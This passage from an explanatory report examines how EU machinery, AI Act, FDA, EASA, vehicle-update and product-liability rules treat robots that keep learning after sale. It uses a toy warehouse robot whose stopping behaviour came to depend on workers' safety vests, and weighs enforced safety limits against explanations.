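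The layer doesn't help explain anything else the robot does, such as why it drove towards the man or took the cream cheese instead of the soup. It also causes unnecessary stops, for example when a worker has to reach into the robot's basket. If robots train with the layer switched on and aren't penalized when it intervenes, training does little to make the policy slow down for people by itself. Engineers should therefore count each intervention during training as a failure.

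The table sets these methods against the five problems that updates cause.

| Method | Explanations expire | Nobody can rerun a decision | Nobody knows why behaviour changed | Tools fit only old parameters | Stated reasons become false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every version | Shows which version an explanation described | Solved, given the inputs, random numbers and software | Provides the versions to compare | Old tools still work on old versions | Allows tests of old text |
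| Test before release | Detected in the cases tested | No help | Shows what changed, not why | No help | Detected if tests overwrite the text |
| Explain the change | Shows what replaced the old explanation | No help | Best available method, but costly | Helped by tools trained on both versions | Little help |
| Train for stable reasons | Less often, but faults may persist | No help | No help | No help | Untested |
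| Limit what can change | Solved only if all permitted versions act alike | Smaller files to store | Solved only if the learning part is readable | Little help | No help |
| Fixed safety layer | Solved for its own stops | Easy for its own stops | Log may give a warning | Needs no such tools | Gives true reasons for its own stops |

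## How approval and liability rules treat machines that keep learning

Regulators mostly limit what a machine may learn in use, or require it to stop learning before they approve it. They rarely ask anyone to explain what it has learned. If the machine hurts someone, liability law can hold the manufacturer responsible for the learned behaviour, even if nobody can explain it.

### Limits on what a robot may teach itself

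The most direct rule is in point 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer sets the limits of each safety function during the risk assessment. The control system must prevent both operators and the machine itself from changing its settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. The rule expressly includes changes made during learning.

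The toy robot's update is a difficult case under this rule because it helped people without vests but let the robot get closer to workers in vests. A strict inspector could call that hazardous, and the rule has no exception for changes that make a robot safer on balance.

The manufacturer can avoid the problem by setting a sensible limit at the start. Suppose the risk assessment requires the robot, at a speed of 0.5, to stop for anyone by a closeness of 0.7. The updated robot stops at about 0.61, within the limit, but under the old parameters it could reach 0.86 with a worker who had no vest. The manufacturer then has to show that no permitted update can make the robot cross the limit, but doesn't have to explain what the robot learned from any update. Showing this is easy for the toy rule but not for a VLA, whose manufacturer would have to enforce the limit in a separate safety layer or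 freeze the policy.

Before a self-evolving machine goes on sale, the manufacturer must also assess the hazards that its "intended evolution" could foreseeably cause. A company that rewards a robot for deliveries per hour can foresee that the robot will learn to pass people closely, but it is much harder to foresee that the robot will learn to rely on vests.

A self-evolving machine must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". Mahler connects this rule with the worry that a machine could learn behaviour not covered by the risk assessment on which its safety certification depends. But he points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that they change their minds. A software update or a new arm may also require a larger space. He again leaves these problems to technical standards.

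An engineer can enforce the movement space with a virtual fence that works regardless of what the robot has learned. The task is harder to define, especially for a VLA that accepts instructions in ordinary words. If the manufacturer defines the task as "handling groceries", a robot that takes the cream cheese instead of the soup is still doing its task. The toy robot is also within its task and space when it drives towards a man in its aisle.

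The duty to keep a self-evolving machine correctable at all times doesn't require anyone to understand the fault either. An engineer could restore the last safe version of the policy without finding out what went wrong with the new one. That works only if somebody kept the old version, which the Machinery Regulation doesn't expressly require. If a robot learns on board and makes no backups, the engineer may have to reset it to factory settings and lose everything useful it has learned.

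### Version logs and foreseen changes

The Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software "uploaded" after the machine goes on sale, and the log must cover the five years after each upload. The word "uploaded" fits a server sending new parameters to a fleet. But when a robot trains a small network on board, nobody uploads anything, so its manufacturer could argue, with support from the wording, that the log can stay empty however much the robot changes. An authority could reply, with support from the log's purpose of demonstrating conformity, that a version the robot made itself matters as much as one it received. Under either reading, the log may leave out a policy that runs inside a conventional safety layer, as may the duty to record safety decisions.

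Point 1.1.9, which deals with tampering, gives the authority a better argument. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any modification, legitimate or not, to its installed software or configuration. New parameters are arguably such a modification even if the robot computed them itself. However, evidence that the parameters changed at 10:16 would not show what they were at 10:14. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, should make these duties more specific. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists designing logs and evidence collection among the standard's uses.

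Data on safety decisions must be kept for only one year, so 18 months after an accident an authority might be able to find out which version of the safety software a robot was running, but not what that software decided.

Authorities can demand a machine's source code if they need it to check conformity. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. This definition fits a safety layer but not billions of learned parameters. An authority that wanted the parameters would probably have to use its broader power to request any information needed to demonstrate conformity.

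Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have its conformity assessed again. A change has to meet several conditions to count:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

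Suppose a fleet of toy robots learns to pass people more closely. The manufacturer certainly planned for the robots to learn. If that general plan covers the new behaviour, nothing the robots learn can be a substantial modification. If the manufacturer must have foreseen the particular behaviour, much of what a VLA learns will be unforeseen. Even then, the change might not count, because an engineer could reverse it by restoring the old parameters, without adding a guard or strengthening the frame. The definition suits physical changes, such as fitting a heavier arm, much better than changes a robot makes by retraining itself.

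It is also unclear who would have to arrange the new assessment. The duty falls on the person who "carries out" the modification, and a robot isn't a person in law. The warehouse supplied the corrections when its supervisors pressed the stop button, but it would be unfair to treat it as the manufacturer for that reason.

A manufacturer can break the law even when what its robot learns isn't a substantial modification. If the robot can teach itself to pass people dangerously, selling it already broke the rule against machines that can make hazardous changes to themselves. But an authority may discover this only after an accident, whereas a substantial modification would require a new assessment before the altered robot could keep working.

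The European Commission is preparing a guide to the Machinery Regulation that may settle some of these questions, though it won't be legally binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings. IBF Solutions' article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that four chapters of the Commission's guide appeared on 19 October 2026, including one on tampering and the version log. The group hadn't fully agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

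### Which robots count as self-evolving

The requirement to keep a version log and the rule against hazardous self-made changes apply to machines in general. Robots with "self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the rules do not define, must also stay within a defined task and space, record their safety decisions, remain correctable and announce their plans. Whether a robot falls into this category also affects who assesses its safety functions.

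An independent organisation, which the law calls a "notified body", must assess self-evolving safety functions. It can examine a sample of the design, verify individual units, or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system. A sample provides little evidence about a system that will soon change, so manufacturers of learning robots would do better to have their procedures for controlling updates assessed. When the safety function is built into a larger machine, the notified body assesses only that function.

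Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, reads "self-evolving" broadly enough to include models that engineers freeze after training, such as reinforcement learning policies and a neural network that detects anomalies in factory equipment. Intertek argues that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from the training, whether or not it continues. It attributes this reading to research and "expert interpretations" but doesn't name any.

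Intertek has a commercial interest in how the rule is read. It says most AI systems in use are frozen. A reading broad enough to cover them would therefore create far more work for certifiers, and the same web page also advertises Intertek's AI assurance programme. Nemko Digital, which also offers compliance services, goes further and claims that any AI system with a safety function must be assessed by a notified body.

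Good arguments nevertheless support the broad reading. Mahler quotes a recital of the Machinery Regulation that justifies the stricter rules partly by the "opacity" of such systems and their dependence on data. A network frozen after training is still opaque and still depends on the data it learned from. For example, a stop function that has learned to recognize people by their vests is dangerous to anyone not wearing one, even if the function never changes again.

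The narrow reading probably fits the wording better. In ordinary language, a frozen network's behaviour doesn't evolve, and the engineers who trained it made any earlier changes. A manufacturer also couldn't assess the "intended evolution" of a network that will never change. And if lawmakers had wanted every learned safety function to need a notified body, they could have written "machine learning" and left out "self-evolving". Still, a manufacturer with a frozen safety function would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading before the guide appears.

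The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't use the phrase "self-evolving", but they make the dispute over its meaning less important. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation has a second list, which includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. The Commission reads the AI Act as classifying AI safety components on either list as high-risk. A frozen camera system that detects people and stops a robot would therefore be high-risk whatever "self-evolving" means.

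A manufacturer may assess a product on the second list without a notified body only if it follows recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. If no such standard exists for learned detectors, the manufacturer needs a notified body. The Commission's draft also treats an AI component as a safety component if its failure, including through "drift", would endanger people.

### Plans for change in other fields

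The AI Act has clearer rules on continued learning than the Machinery Regulation. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change, but for systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This condition is stricter than asking whether the manufacturer foresaw learning in general, because the provider has to specify the changes before the assessment.

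Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased output affects the data it receives later. If the toy robot stopped mainly for workers in vests and then trained on recordings of its own stops, the training would strengthen the link between vests and stopping. The provider must reduce this risk as far as possible. These articles stopped applying directly to machinery in July 2026.

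The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for approving changes in advance. A medical device manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance for devices that use AI, the plan describes the intended modifications, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application, provided it follows the plan. The updates can be automatic and can differ from one hospital to another.

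The toy robot isn't a medical device, but a similar plan for it might let training alter the three multipliers and require every new version to be tested on 500 recorded encounters with people. If the robot went past a closeness of 0.7 in any encounter, the manufacturer couldn't release that version. Nobody would have to explain the new multipliers. The plan would protect people without vests only if its author thought to include them in the tests.

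The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious about learning and asks for more explanation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers freeze before approval and leaves learning in operation for later work. The paper distinguishes between explanations for people using a system during a flight and explanations for engineers and investigators. The agency also expects developers to provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. It can ask for this partly because the model will not have changed between approval and investigation.

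For cars, UN Regulation No 156 requires manufacturers to operate an approved system for managing software updates. They must keep track of software versions and check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to extend the approval or get a new one. This procedure assumes that the manufacturer finishes and checks an update before installing it in customers' cars. If a car retrained its own braking network, the new version would be in use before the manufacturer had checked it.

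### Liability after an accident

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale or into service after that date.

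A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. That defence isn't available if the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. A company that sends new parameters to its robots every minute therefore can't escape liability by proving that they were safe when they left the factory. A robot that learns on board, without a connection to its manufacturer, is a harder case, but an injured person can argue that the defect was there from the beginning because the manufacturer sold a robot that could learn something dangerous.

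The injured worker still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his injury. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. In the toy example, the record and the parameters would be enough to show that the robot would have stopped if he had worn a vest.

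If a robot runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), the company might disclose a 6 GB file that the claimant can't interpret. The EU Product Liability Directive lets courts require evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is the closest the Directive comes to a right to an explanation of a robot's failure, but the company may only have to organise the evidence it already has.

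The Directive also helps people who can't prove how a robot failed. A court must presume a defect in several situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

A breach of the rule against machines making hazardous changes to themselves could therefore help the worker in court. A missing version log might not help, because the duty to keep one exists to demonstrate conformity rather than to prevent collisions.

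If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the worker only has to show that this is likely. A recital gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and makes clear that he doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Deleted versions are still a weak point because a company must disclose only evidence "at its disposal", and it could claim that parameters it overwrote at 10:16 no longer qualify. The worker would then have to rely on another presumption, which the company would find harder to rebut without the old version. This gives the company a reason to keep versions that are likely to clear it. But a saved copy of the toy rule would prove the worker's case, so a company that suspected such a fault would be better off deleting the copy,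 unless courts treated the deletion as a failure to disclose.

Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. For a product that the manufacturer keeps updating, the relevant time includes the period when the manufacturer still controlled it. The maker of the toy robot would struggle to use this defence, because removing the vest in a test would have revealed the fault. As it becomes easier to test a policy with altered inputs, other manufacturers will find it harder to claim that a similar fault was undiscoverable.

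### Whether limits can replace explanations

A limit that makes a robot stop before it reaches a closeness of 0.7 protects even a visitor who has never read the robot's screen. Unlike an explanation, the limit still applies after the next update, and an inspector can check it by putting a dummy in the aisle. If a robot provably can't hit anyone, it would be strange to forbid it to learn just because nobody can explain its improvements.

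But someone has to know which limits to set. A limit on how close a robot arm may come to a person doesn't stop it from lifting a bowl into the person's face. Limits also work best for hazards that a sensor can measure, and gentle handling of patients is much harder to express as a number. An approved plan that relies on tests is weaker still, because the people who write it may need explanations to choose the right tests.

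A robot can also treat people badly without crossing a limit. Suppose it stops at a closeness of 0.46 for workers in vests and 0.69 for everyone else. It would pass every test of the 0.7 limit but stop alarmingly close to workers without vests all day. They could reasonably ask why, and telling them that the robot stays within the limit wouldn't explain it.

An enforced physical limit is therefore better evidence than any explanation currently available for a VLA when deciding whether a robot may keep learning near people. The limit is much less useful after it fails. If the robot hits someone at a closeness of 1, everybody knows it should have stopped at 0.7, but an engineer still has to find out whether the sensor, the code or the brakes failed before anyone can safely switch it back on.
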